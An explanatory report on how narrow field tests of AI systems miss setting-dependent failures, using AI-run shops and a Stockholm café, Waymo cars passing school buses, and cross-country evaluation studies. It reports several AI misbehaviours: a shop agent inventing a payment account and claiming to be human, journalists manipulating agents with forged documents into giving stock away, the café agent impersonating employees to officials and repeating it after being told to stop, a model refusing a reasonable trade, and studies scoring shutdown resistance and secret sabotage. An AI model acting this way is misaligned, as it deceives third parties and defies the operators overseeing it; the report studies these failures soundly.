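# Field Testing AI Systems Across Different Communities

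## What a field test samples

A field test is a trial in which people use or encounter an AI system in ordinary or near-ordinary conditions while somebody records the results. The system can be a robot in a hospital corridor, a driverless car, or a software agent, which is a program that takes actions on its own, such as ordering stock for an office shop. The most common of the cheaper tests is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with scored answers, but it leaves out the people who will live with the system. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) divides the remaining work between red teaming, in which testers deliberately provoke failures to identify what can go wrong, and field testing, which determines how far the failures extend in regular use. The extent of failures in regular use includes people and places beyond those in the test, so the findings depend heavily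 on what the test sampled.

Suppose a company builds a robot that checks patients in at clinics and hopes to sell it in five countries. It runs a field test with two robots in each of two clinics in the same town. A unit is one deployed copy of the system, so the company has four units. A site is a place where the system is tested, in this case a clinic, so the company has two sites. A community is the people at a site who share the language, rules, institutions and habits that shape how they deal with the system. The two clinics very probably serve the same community. The target communities are all those where the company intends to use the robot and that it wants to learn about from the test. There are at least five, and likely more, since a country with several languages or health systems contains several communities.

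*Representation in AI Evaluations* (Bergman, Hendricks and colleagues, 2023) recommends choosing target communities by asking what a test should represent, and then whom. One of its hypothetical cases is a program for detecting Portuguese hate speech worldwide. Portuguese is an official language in ten nations, but a random sample of Portuguese text from the web would come overwhelmingly from Brazil. A program could do well on that sample and still fail in Mozambique, or misjudge *bicha*, which means a queue in Portugal and is a slur in Brazil. The number of examples needed from each community therefore does not follow from its population.

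### Five samples at once

The clinic test draws at least five samples at once, and each has its own size. The company samples units (four robots, perhaps all from one production batch), people (whoever fell ill in that town), situations (routine appointments and the odd emergency, but no power cuts), time (a month in spring) and communities (only one). A month is a small sample of time because the software may change by autumn, and people often treat a machine differently once it stops being new.

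A large number on one of these counts can make it easy to miss a small number on another. Suppose the robots handle 10,000 check-ins in one town, and patients complete 95% of them without help. If the check-ins are treated as independent, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 / 10,000), or about 0.4 percentage points. (Check-ins by the same patient tend to resemble each other, so the true margin is somewhat wider.) That estimate is precise for this town, but the test has sampled only one town. The rate might be 70% in another town where patients carry a different kind of identity card, and more check-ins in the first town would not reveal that.

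Adding sites to a field test does not automatically add communities. *Peek into the 'White-Box' (2025)* studied how bystanders react to an uncertain urban robot. The researchers put a puddle with leaves in the robot's path at three locations and ran the robot for 15.5 hours in all. The locations covered a decent range of situations, since people hurried past on a pavement and a main footpath and lingered in a courtyard. But all three were on one university campus, on weekdays during the semester, so the study sampled only one community.

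Recruiting people of different nationalities does not solve the problem either. *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication* (2026) reports a museum experiment, with 139 participants, on how a robot shows people what it is doing and about to do. About 18% of them, at most 25 people, came from outside Europe, from Asia, Africa, Australia and North and South America. All of them met the robot under the same arrangements. Someone from Nairobi in a European museum follows the museum's rules, so the experiment does not show how the same person would treat the robot in a Nairobi post office.

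### Internal and external validity

Methodologists say a result has internal validity if it is true of the test itself, and external validity if it also holds elsewhere. Suppose waiting times at the two clinics fell by five minutes after the robots arrived. If an extra nurse started work the same week, the company cannot tell which caused the drop, and the result lacks internal validity. If the company assigns mornings at random to the robots or to the human receptionist, and waits are still five minutes shorter with the robots, it has a sound finding about those clinics in that month. Whether the robots would also cut waits by five minutes at a clinic abroad, or would lengthen them by ten, is a question of external validity.

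Researchers often choose their setting with one of the two in mind. In *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 86 studies of robots that run on large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots. They describe laboratory experiments as a way to isolate what one capability contributes, because the investigator controls the variables. They describe field deployments as a way to test whether a robot copes in classrooms, homes and festivals. *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026) notes, in its account of earlier work, that field studies also reveal things a laboratory would not, such as different patterns of attention and gaze.

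A field test is realistic only for the place where it is run, so realism alone does not give it external validity. Applying the result to a second place requires either evidence from that place or a reason to think the two are alike in the ways that matter. In practice, many researchers simply assume that they are. *REFLECTing SPERET* (2025), a study of ethics and privacy in eye-tracking research, quotes a researcher who said, "We do assume that future participants behave similarly to our tested sample." The same researcher added that they might not. Another said that the participants were mostly student volunteers whom the team already knew.

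### Why a behaviour can go unseen

Some behaviour is setting-dependent, meaning it occurs in some communities and rarely or never in others. A test can miss such behaviour for three reasons, and the clinic robot can illustrate each.

A field test may miss a fault because the test site lacks the conditions that trigger it. If the robot files patients under the last word of their name, it will work in a test town where everyone has one family name. But in a target country where people have two family names and relatives share the last one, it will merge the records of cousins. The test could not have exposed this fault. Similarly, Bergman and colleagues point out that a developer who tests a sign-reading model only on American street signs cannot know how it will do in Britain, which follows a different standard.

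People in different places may respond differently to the same event. Suppose the robot occasionally tells a patient, wrongly, that the doctor has cancelled. In the test town, patients complain at the desk and a receptionist corrects the mistake. Elsewhere, patients take a clinic announcement as an instruction and go home untreated, so the same error rate causes more harm. *WEIRD ICWSM* (2024) cites research finding that Arab users regard fitness trackers as advisory, while users in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies regard them as prescriptive. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) found that a humanlike chatbot design led people to see more human qualities in the machine, but that its effects on engagement and trust differed around the world. One of the paper's two studies surveyed 1,100 people in ten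 countries and nine languages.

The behaviour may also happen in plain view without anyone recording it. Suppose the robot sometimes switches to the wrong language halfway through a check-in, and a receptionist finishes it by hand. The robot logs a completed check-in and the clinic has no form for reporting the switch, so the company counts the check-in as a success.

The reasons a field test misses a problem have different remedies. A longer test helps if the trigger is rare in the town, but not if it doesn't exist there. Learning how another community responds requires testing with people from that community. Poor recording is the easiest to fix, and until it is fixed, tests at new sites will have the same gaps.

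### Four claims a test might support

Whether a sample is too narrow depends on the claim. In *Whose Good, Whose Place?*, Nemkova, Indukuri and Charles (2026) ask authors to match their evidence to the strength of their claims: a simulation can support a claim about how agents coordinate, and a benchmark can support one about task performance, but neither shows that a community benefits. Field tests need the same care because people use them to support four different claims.

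A field test can most easily show that a behaviour is possible, because one well-documented case from any site is enough. If a robot merged two patients' records once, it can do so again. The absence of a behaviour is much weaker evidence that it can't occur, because an uneventful month in a town without the trigger doesn't show what the robot would do if the trigger were present.

Estimating how often the behaviour occurs across the target communities requires a sample of communities. Suppose the robot misfiles 1% of patients in four of the five countries and 20% in the fifth, with equal use in each. A company that tests in only one of the four will report a rate of 1%, with a narrow margin of error, although the overall rate is 4.8%.

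To claim that a system does better than an alternative, the investigator has to test both. A 95% completion rate is not a reason to use the system if the receptionist completes 99%. The choice of alternative also affects what the test can show. *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies* (Kim and Jeon, 2026), a review of care robot trials, accepted comparisons with standard care, a waiting list, a reading or tablet session of equal length, or the same robot switched off. If a robot does better than a waiting list, the benefit may have come from the company of the person who brought it into the room.

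The hardest claim to support is that a result will hold in a particular new community, such as one district hospital. An average over past sites is not enough, as Kim and Jeon's figures show. They pooled randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the robot, and measured effects in standard deviations, with positive numbers favouring the robot. For neuropsychiatric symptoms, the average effect over six studies was 0.44, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.84, which suggests a benefit on average. But the prediction interval, the range in which the effect in one new setting should fall, ran from −0.42 to 1.30, so residents of a new care home could plausibly do worse. The prediction intervals for all seven outcomes they pooled included zero. Some of the width of these intervals reflects different robots, different patients and very small numbers of studies rather than differences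 between communities, though the manager of a new care home faces the same uncertainty whatever its source.

### How narrow current samples are

The best recent count for AI agents is by Nemkova and colleagues, who looked at "agentic AI for social good", meaning agents for purposes such as disaster response, public health or public administration. They searched four academic databases with queries for each of the 17 United Nations Sustainable Development Goals, found 177 candidate papers and kept 112, all published between 2015 and 2026. Two language models labelled every candidate using only its title and abstract, and one author then labelled 50 papers without seeing the models' labels.

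Only 28 of the 112 papers reported any deployment or small test. Of those, 5 were field deployments and 23 were small tests, a category that includes studies with recruited participants. Five papers were labeled as field studies under a separate category for the main type of evaluation. Just 14 papers named a specific country, city, region or population. None of these were among the 47 papers that the team grouped under institutional and social-policy goals, where local law and administration presumably matter most.

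Abstracts are an imperfect guide to what a team did, and Nemkova and colleagues claim only to describe how papers present themselves. A paper whose abstract omits its pilot would count as untested, so 28 may be too low. Each model agreed with the human coder on the deployment label 70% of the time, though in a subsample that deliberately included many of the hard cases. Even if the true figure were double 28, half of these papers would still have had no trial involving real people.

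Robotics has more trials, and the problem there is who takes part. Seaborn, Barbareschi and Chandra (2023), in *Not Only WEIRD but "Uncanny"?*, reviewed papers from the main human-robot interaction conference from 2006 to 2022. They kept every paper with at least one human participant and enough detail to use, leaving 749 papers and 827 studies. They recorded each study's location and, separately, its participants' nationalities, since a university campus may have people of many nationalities.

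The studies reported 272 locations, of which 203 were in Western countries, including 112 in the United States. The other 69 were also concentrated, with 42 in Japan and 9 in South Korea. All but 6 of the 272 were in countries above the reviewers' income threshold for "rich".

For nationality, the measure was a country's share of the participants divided by its share of the world's population, so 1 means proportional representation. Americans made up 6,363 of the 9,977 participants of known nationality, or 64%. The United States has roughly 4% of the world's population, so its ratio is about 15. India, with 171 participants, has a ratio of about 0.1. The ratio goes back to Linxen (2021), who found that 73% of the findings from 2016 to 2020 at CHI, a large conference on human-computer interaction, were based on Western samples.

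Missing data weakens the robotics count. Only 259 of the 827 studies stated a location and only 74 gave nationalities, so the Western majority holds only among the studies that reported this information, and the rest could differ. If American teams are the most likely to think their location isn't worth mentioning, which seems plausible, the full set of studies is even more Western than the count suggests.

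Nobody seems to have repeated the count for the whole conference since, but several narrower reviews have similar findings. *A Decade of Human-Robot Interaction Through Immersive Lenses* (2026) covers social-robot research that uses virtual or augmented reality, and finds that the United States and Germany lead and the Global South is nearly absent. *Who are CUIs Really For?* (2023) reviews research on conversational agents, and finds that 94% of the 85 papers with participants drew them solely or mostly from North America and Europe.

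Research on care for older people comes from a wider range of places. Of the 59 studies in *Humanoid Robot–Assisted Support for Health Care in Older Adults*, 49 took place in real-world settings, and Asian teams produced 15 of them and European teams 20. Kim and Jeon's 34 trials come from 17 countries. The gaps are in poorer places. The studies behind the sixteen systematic reviews in *From Social Robotics to Ecological Cognitive Care* span every continent except Africa, and none of the 15 studies in *Older adults' participation and experiences in design thinking for AI-driven assistive technology* took place in a low-income country.

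A literature can cover 17 countries even when each test in it covers only one. *A Systematic Review on Reproducibility in Child-Robot Interaction* (2023) is unusual in directly counting the papers that reported collecting data in more than one country. It found 3 out of about 296 (a total inferred from its percentages).

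## What small deployments missed: an AI shopkeeper and driverless cars near school buses

A count of studies can show how narrow field tests are, but not what the narrow tests missed. Finding that out requires a system that ran in a few places for a while and then did something unexpected in another. Two recent cases come close. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, ran a shopkeeping agent in its own offices and then installed it in a newspaper's newsroom. Waymo's driverless taxis drove past stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin. In both cases, other things changed along with the place, so it takes some care to judge how much of the difference is due to the place.

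### The shop in Anthropic's lunchroom

In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a firm that evaluates the safety of AI systems, put an agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some stackable baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers over Slack, a workplace chat program. It could search the web, keep notes and email requests for physical help. Andon's staff restocked the shop and, without telling the agent, also acted as its wholesaler.

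The shop lost money. Staff talked the agent into handing out discount codes and even free goods, including a tungsten cube. The cubes had become popular after one employee jokingly asked for one. The agent quoted prices for them without checking what they cost, which led to the steepest fall in the shop's value. It also made mistakes without any pressure from staff. It charged $3 for a Coke Zero next to a staff fridge that held the same drink for free. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up, and at one point it claimed to be a person who would deliver orders in a blue blazer.

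Almost all the customers in this test worked for a company that builds such agents, and they tried to make this one misbehave as soon as they could chat with it. The test was therefore probably harder on the agent's resistance to bargaining than an ordinary office would be. It was easier in another way, because these customers could recognise a false claim from a language model. People who trust machines more might have paid into the made-up account and waited for the man in the blazer to arrive.

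Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item, compare suppliers in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. New instructions made it check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. Anthropic also added a supervising agent called the "CEO" and another agent that made custom clothing. The company opened a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London. Weeks with a loss became rare as the phase went on.

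It is hard to say which change made the shop profitable. After the supervisor arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, both of which cost the shop the whole sale. The supervisor refused more than a hundred requests for leniency towards customers but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic thinks the shop may have made money in spite of its supervisor, and gives more credit to the compulsory checks.

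The customers, Anthropic's staff, had also begun to tire of pressing the agent for deals. This is a novelty effect, a change in behaviour that happens because a system is new and fades with use. Fewer demands for discounts would have raised profits even if the agent had not improved.

Results from New York and London could have shown whether the agent did as well outside San Francisco, but Anthropic's published profit figures combine all locations. London might have lost money every week while San Francisco's profits covered the losses. Even separate figures would have compared only three offices of one company, which are probably little more than one community.

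The law differs between those cities, and two episodes suggest that this matters. The agent was ready to fix a price for a large quantity of onions to be bought in January, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. It also offered an employee $10 an hour to guard the shop, which is below California's minimum wage. Both times, someone who happened to know the rule noticed the problem. Anthropic describes no similar episode under British law, perhaps because there was none or because nobody in the London office knew the relevant rule.

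### Seventy journalists

In mid-November 2025 The Wall Street Journal let the agent run a machine in its newsroom for three weeks. The machine was a cabinet with a fridge and a touch screen. It had no sensors or locks, so a journalist had to stock it and log its contents. The trial began with the older setup, which ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. The agent followed its rules while only a handful of colleagues were in the Slack channel.

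Then nearly 70 journalists joined. They bargained with the agent, in one case for more than 140 messages, misled it about its situation and cited company rules that did not exist. The agent cut every price to zero. It also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, a live fish and some wine, gave them all away, and ended up more than $1,000 in the red.

After about a week the newsroom switched to the newer setup, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the supervising agent, so the loss of over $1,000 came from the older one. The newer version refused price cuts and special requests for a while. Then a journalist produced forged company documents, both agents accepted them, and everything was free again.

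The newsroom trial shows that people can talk the newer setup into giving its stock away. It shows much less clearly that journalists are harder on an agent than other people are, because the number of users rose at the same time. Suppose each user has a 2% chance in a given week of finding an argument that makes the agent abandon its prices. The chance that at least one user succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%, with 5 users and 1 − 0.98⁷⁰, or about 76%, with 70. This increase comes entirely from the number of users, whatever their profession. The calculation also treats users as working independently, but in a shared channel everyone can read the argument that worked and improve on it.

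A trial with five users would therefore most likely have found the shopkeeper strict. Everyone used the same agent, so one person's success lowered the price for all of them. If each journalist had dealt with a separate copy, a single success would have cost only the price of a few snacks.

Anthropic and Andon also attributed the agent's behavior to its context window filling up. The context window is the limited amount of text a model can take in at once, and when it fills, the model may follow its original instructions less reliably. More users would fill it faster. Anthropic also said that the model in the experiment had fewer safeguards than its public model, so the newsroom result applies to that version and may overstate how easily people could mislead the public one.

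The closest thing to a matched comparison is between the newer setup in Anthropic's offices, where it mostly made money, and the same general setup in the newsroom, where it stopped charging. That contrast suggests that who the customers are, and what they are trying to do, can matter more than a new model. Several things stop it from being a clean comparison:

- Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions during the office trial, and says there was no clean break between its phases.
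- The office profits combine all the locations, so no single office can be set beside the newsroom.
- All three offices belonged to the company that built the agent.
- Anthropic had invited the journalists to test the agent, because its own staff had slowed down. Most offices do not contain dozens of people with permission to break the vending machine.
- The newer setup reached the newsroom second, after the journalists had practised for a week on the older one.

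### A shop and a café open to the public

Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* mentions that Andon also has vending machines in the offices of OpenAI and xAI, where the customers also work at AI companies. In 2026 Andon went beyond that group by opening two businesses to the public.

Andon Market is a shop in San Francisco. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, the owners gave an AI agent named Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired people, but also made mistakes with their schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders. Fortune (2026) adds that Andon formally employed the two full-time workers and guaranteed their pay.

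The most detailed figures come from *Vending-Bench*, a conference talk by Andon's co-founder (Petersson, 2026). Between 4 March and 22 June, three Claude models ran the shop in succession, and it made 512 sales worth $17,194. Running the models cost $15,744, or about 92 cents for every dollar of sales. The bank balance fell from about $100,000 to $66,612, and rent caused one large drop.

The other business was a café in Stockholm, run by an agent named Mona that used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. In *Andon Labs deploys AI agent to autonomously run a café in Stockholm*, Petersson wrote that the purpose was to move the experiment 9,000 kilometres and add "European bureaucracy". Much besides the country changed between the two businesses, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of a second community.

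| Deployment | Business | Models | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, San Francisco, 2025 | Small office shop | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Staff of an AI company |
| Anthropic, San Francisco, New York and London, 2025 | Office machines and custom goods | Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5 | Staff of the same company |
| Newsroom, late 2025 | Office machine | Claude Sonnet 3.7, then 4.5 | Journalists invited to test the agent |
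| Andon Market, San Francisco, 2026 | Shop | Claude Sonnet 4.6, then Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | The public |
| Andon Café, Stockholm, 2026 | Café | Gemini 3.1 Pro, then GPT-5.5 | The public |

Which business did worse depends on how losses are measured. Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) reported in June that a screen in the café showed a balance of 18,486 kronor, down from 300,000 (about $28,000) on 15 March. That is a loss of 94%, compared with about a third for the San Francisco shop, so Stockholm looks much harder. In dollars, however, San Francisco lost more, about $33,000 compared with $26,000. Petersson puts the Gemini agent's loss at only about $6,000, because he leaves out fixed costs and subtracts $9,000 in takings from roughly $15,000 paid to suppliers. Anyone comparing sites has to choose one of these measures first, preferably before seeing which gives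 the more appealing result.

Some of Mona's mistakes had little to do with Sweden. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove, as well as 6,000 napkins and 3,000 nitrile gloves. Luna also over-ordered in San Francisco. When a customer wrote to claim a 99% discount, Mona explained how to get it at the till. Claudius had also given discounts too freely in Anthropic's office. Local custom is an unlikely cause of these faults, because they appeared under two models, in two countries and in different lines of business.

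The dealings with Swedish authorities are more likely examples of behaviour that depends on the setting. Many official services in Sweden ask users to log in with BankID, an electronic identity that banks issue to individual people and that an AI agent does not have. Willison (2026), a software developer, quotes Andon's account of how Mona applied for permission to put tables outside. The police service for these permits did not require BankID, so the agent could apply by itself. It attached its own sketch of a street it had never seen, and the police sent the sketch back for revision, though the application eventually succeeded. If the police had required BankID, Mona would have needed a human to get the permit, and Andon would not have seen it send the police such a sketch.

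PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* describes a more serious incident. Mona wrote to the alcohol licensing department under the names of Andon employees, reasoning that officials would answer a person faster. Andon told the agent to stop, but it did the same thing again under another colleague's name. Swedish bureaucracy may not be the cause, since alcohol sellers in California also need licences, and Claudius claimed to be human in San Francisco when no officials were involved. To find out whether Swedish procedures make impersonation more likely, Andon would have to run the same agent through licence applications in both Sweden and California.

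Fortune reports that Swedish labour inspectors also examined the café and passed it. Because Andon was the legal employer, the inspection is better evidence about Andon's contracts than about whether an agent left to itself would follow Swedish labour law.

Willison objects to the whole arrangement because it takes up the time of police officers and suppliers who never agreed to take part. The field test also has a measurement problem, because these people were participants in it and nobody knows how many there were or how the agent's mistakes affected them.

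Andon later replaced Gemini with GPT-5.5. Profits then improved a little, and the new model was harder to fool. However, it also refused to give a free item to an influencer who offered publicity to 17,000 followers in return, a trade Petersson thought was reasonable. He warns that the two models are hard to compare because Gemini ran the café while newspapers were writing about it. The sales figures fit his warning. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reported more than $5,700 in sales by early May, about three weeks after the café opened. If Gemini's total was $9,000 when it left around the beginning of June, more than half came in those first weeks, and GPT-5.5 took over after most of the curious visitors had already come.

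To separate the model from its surroundings, Petersson's team copies a real deployment at a chosen moment, with all its history, and lets different models continue from there in simulation. They tried this with a radio station that Andon had handed to an AI presenter. The presenter, running on Gemini, had played "Erika", a marching song of the German army under the Nazis, and apologised after listeners explained its history. The team replayed the request 25 times for each of four models. Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 refused every time. (Refusing 25 times out of 25 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%.)

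The replay tested different models in the same setting, which none of the shops did. But it could not have found the problem, because that required a listener who asked for the song and others who knew what it was.

### Passing the school buses

Waymo's deployment, by contrast, was large. By July 2025 its cars had driven 100 million miles without a human driver, and they were adding about two million a week. American law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out.

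On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street beside a stopped school bus. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and past the extended stop arm on the other side. After the media reported the incident, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened an inquiry on 17 October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists one report of the problem, the one in the media, and none from the manufacturer. The agency judged that similar incidents had probably happened before, given how far the fleet had driven.

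Waymo's cars were already passing stopped school buses in Austin. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025) is a letter sent to Waymo on 24 November by the head of NHTSA's defect investigations. The Austin school district had documented 19 passes and asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when children travel to and from school. Topka asked whether Waymo had done so, whether it had fixed the software and whether it would issue a recall. On 10 December Waymo notified the agency that it was recalling 3,067 vehicles, which meant updating their software.

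The passes continued, and Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reports that the district had counted about two dozen by January, none of which led to a collision. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents and recommends changes, began its own inquiry that month. Its preliminary report covers a pass on 12 January and mentions another, two days later, in which the bus was on a special-needs route. Talk1370, an Austin radio station, reported one more on 25 March. School Transportation News' *Investigation into Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continues Following Latest Collision with Student* refers to several attempts to correct the problem, and Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* concludes that the recall did not fully solve it.

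It is hard to tell from the counts whether the recall helped at all. There were nineteen passes in about 13 school weeks, or roughly 1.5 a week, and the next five or so came in perhaps five school weeks, excluding holidays, or about one a week. With rounded numbers this small, chance could easily produce such a drop. Some of the passes the district added later may also have come from older footage.

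A count of passes would not show how the one on 12 January happened. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three human drivers then went past the bus in the lane beside it. The car prompted a remote human assistant in Novi, Michigan, to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. After a fourth human driver passed, the assistant answered "No", and the car drove on while the bus's stop arms were still out, followed by a fifth human driver.

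Waymo's chief safety officer said he was confident that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers are. The five human drivers who passed one bus on East Oltorf Street make that believable. Establishing it would require counting how often Waymo's cars and human drivers each meet a stopped bus, and how often each pass it.

### Local conditions, a software change or better records

Cities are also hard to compare, because the Austin list gives the number of passes but not the number of encounters, and NHTSA's document gives miles for the whole fleet but not for each city. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 26 million miles while Austin recorded its first 19 passes. That is at least about 0.7 passes per million fleet miles, since other cities may have had passes too.

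The number of passes across Waymo's fleet implied by the 19 in Austin depends heavily on Austin's share of the fleet's encounters with stopped school buses. If that share was 5% and the cars failed equally often everywhere, one would expect 19 / 0.05 = 380 passes in total, with about 360 outside Austin that went unreported or at least uncounted. If the share was 20%, the total would be 95, with 76 elsewhere. Mileage would be a rough substitute for encounters, since cars can drive many miles on motorways or at night without meeting a stopped school bus.

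Local conditions may affect how often the cars pass stopped school buses, but they probably do not explain why they do it at all. They could explain a cluster in Austin. East Oltorf Street has two lanes in each direction and a turning lane, with no barrier between them, so a car can face a bus from four lanes away. Drivers there also seem to pass buses freely, which puts a car that stops in an unusual position, with traffic flowing around it. But the Atlanta car came from a side street and passed within a few feet of the bus, and the two places share no obvious local trigger. An unfamiliar rule is not a good explanation either, because every American state has a law against passing a stopped school bus.

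A software change is a plausible explanation because all the cars ran the same generation of Waymo's driving system, and a fault in it would appear in several cities at once. Reuters' *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) says the Texas officials counted their passes from the start of the school year. That would fit a summer update that made the cars worse, but it would equally fit an older fault, since few school buses run in July. Footage from the previous spring and a record of which version each car was running could help distinguish the two. The car's software was also not the only weak point. In the January pass, the car stopped correctly, and a person hundreds of miles away gave it the wrong answer. If the same staff advise cars in several cities, those cities share this weakness too.

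The problem became visible where it did because local records were better there. The Austin bus in the January incident had external cameras, including stop-arm cameras, which photograph vehicles that fail to stop. A district with such cameras can search its own footage for Waymo cars, and the 19 documented incidents probably came from such a search. NHTSA learned of Atlanta's first known case through the media. Because no crash occurred, the same behaviour would have left no public record in a city where nobody filmed the car or checked the footage.

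The agent at the Stockholm café made the same kind of mistake on a smaller scale. When Andon asked it to justify the café's opening hours, GPT-5.5 looked at past sales and concluded that the hours were ideal because there had been no sales outside them. But the café had never been open outside those hours. An absence of reported passes in Phoenix or San Francisco would be equally uninformative unless someone there had looked for them, and neither agency's account covers whether other school districts checked their cameras.

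The most likely explanation is that Waymo's cars had a fault across the fleet, and that Austin found so many cases because it kept good records. The fact that Waymo cars passed stopped school buses in two states supports this, as does NHTSA's expectation that there were earlier incidents. Austin's streets may still have made the fault several times more frequent there. Koopman expects the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months, but a smaller study could test this explanation sooner. An investigator could take stop-arm footage from a third Waymo city for the same school weeks, count every encounter between a Waymo car and a stopped bus, and compare the share in which the car passed the bus with Austin's share.

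## Listing what could change from one community to another

The people who investigated the Austin buses and the Stockholm café started with a surprising event and looked for local facts that might explain it. A tester can also list community features that could change the behaviour under test before choosing any site. The tester should be able to check each feature without running the system in that community, such as whether school buses carry cameras or whether a permit office asks for a personal login. For each feature, the tester writes down what people or the system are predicted to do differently and a measure that would show it.

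Researchers have to write the list before choosing sites because any two towns differ in hundreds of ways. If a robot does badly in one town, someone who looks for reasons afterwards will find plenty, and results from two sites will fit most of those reasons equally well. A prediction made in advance could turn out wrong, so it deserves more trust when it turns out right.

It's better to start the list from the kinds of features researchers have studied, because a list written from memory tends to fill up with stereotypes. However, most of the evidence on these features comes from small samples, simulations or surveys.

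### Local products and language

Berengueres (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Agents in the Supermarket?*, tested two AI agents that operate a web browser by themselves, OpenAI's Atlas and the Swedish agent Strawberry. The agents played a game in which they saw the fronts of two food packages and had to click on the product with less sugar, so guessing would score about 50%. On products from the United States, Australia and Kazakhstan, each agent got 40 of 45 comparisons right (89%). On Swedish products, Strawberry got 13 of 21 right (62%) and Atlas got 12 of 21 (57%).

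The study used 25 products. The seven Swedish products make 21 pairs, and the six from each of the other countries make 15, so the same few packages appear repeatedly. An agent could make all of its eight or nine Swedish mistakes by badly misjudging only two products. The 95% confidence interval for the two agents' combined Swedish score runs from 43% to 74%. That calculation treats all 42 answers as independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. Atlas got only 10 of 15 right on American products, which is closer to its Swedish score than to its perfect scores in Australia and Kazakhstan.

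The Swedish pairs were probably harder too. Berengueres mentions that the Swedish products had less sugar on average, and the published sugar contents show that they were also closer together. Pairs of Swedish products differed by about 10 percentage points on average, compared with 15 for the Australian products, 24 for the American ones and 27 for the Kazakh ones. Ranking Nutella and sliced bread by sugar is easier than ranking a mozzarella burger (17% sugar) and a Caesar salad (14%). But this can't be the whole explanation, because Vegemite, Weetabix and an Australian yoghurt were all within two points of each other and Atlas still put them in the right order.

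The feature worth listing from this study is the share of products that people can buy only locally, rather than the country. The Kazakh set included Oreo, Nutella and Activia, which shops sell in dozens of countries, while the Swedish set included vegetarian meatballs and a cinnamon bun. A different choice of products from Kazakh shelves might have produced a score as low as Sweden's. For a shopkeeping agent, a tester would predict that it gets the item or the price wrong more often for local products than for international brands, and would measure the error rate for each.

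Many of the Swedish packages combined an unfamiliar product with an unfamiliar language, so the study can't separate the effects of the two. Someone could separate them in an afternoon by showing the agents an international brand with a Swedish label and a Swedish brand with an English label. Quick checks like this need no site or participants, and they can show whether a feature belongs on the list.

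### What people bring to the conversation

People in another community may also bring a system different problems. *CuBEs* (Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji, 2026) studied this with simulated conversations. One language model wrote scenarios set in a particular country, another played the user, and a model then scored the transcript for a given behaviour from 1 (absent) to 10 (strongly present). The scenarios covered work, health and family life in 12 countries, and others named no country, for comparison. The study tested 13 models for six behaviours: political bias, implicit stereotyping, favouring the model's own output, resisting shutdown, encouraging a user's delusions, and secretly carrying out a harmful task on instruction.

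The scenarios with no country were sometimes badly misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 8.78 for political bias in them, but averaged only 2.72 across the 12 countries. Kimi K2, a Chinese model, scored 4.67 for secret sabotage with no country, but averaged 8.31 across the countries. A developer who relied on the scenarios with no country would have overestimated Claude's political bias and underestimated Kimi K2's secret sabotage.

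The topics of the political scenarios changed along with the country. Scenarios with no country tended to be about American conservatives and progressives, while those set outside the West involved religion and colonial history. Claude's lower score may therefore have more to do with the subject of the argument than with where the user lives, which makes "which disputes people raise" a better entry for the list than "Egypt".

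Many of the smaller differences could be due to chance, since each country's average for a given model and behaviour comes from about nine conversations. For 14 of the 78 combinations of model and behaviour, the 95% interval for the gap between the no-country score and the country average excluded zero. Chance alone would produce about four, so some of these gaps are real, but most combinations showed no clear gap.

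Comparisons between individual countries are even less reliable. For the models whose scores varied most, the highest and lowest scores were more than four points apart on average. But the published intervals suggest that an average of nine conversations often has a standard error of a point or slightly more. With that much error, the highest and lowest of 13 such averages would typically be three or four points apart even if the setting made no difference.

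Ayad and colleagues also asked people what counts as each behaviour. Sixty annotators, five from each country, read 31 short dialogues written for their own country and marked whether the AI showed the behaviour fully, partly or not at all. In one dialogue for the Philippines, a user blamed an illness on *usog*, a folk explanation. The AI put medical causes first but helped the user record the symptoms and the visit they suspected had caused them. Annotators had to decide whether that help endorsed the belief.

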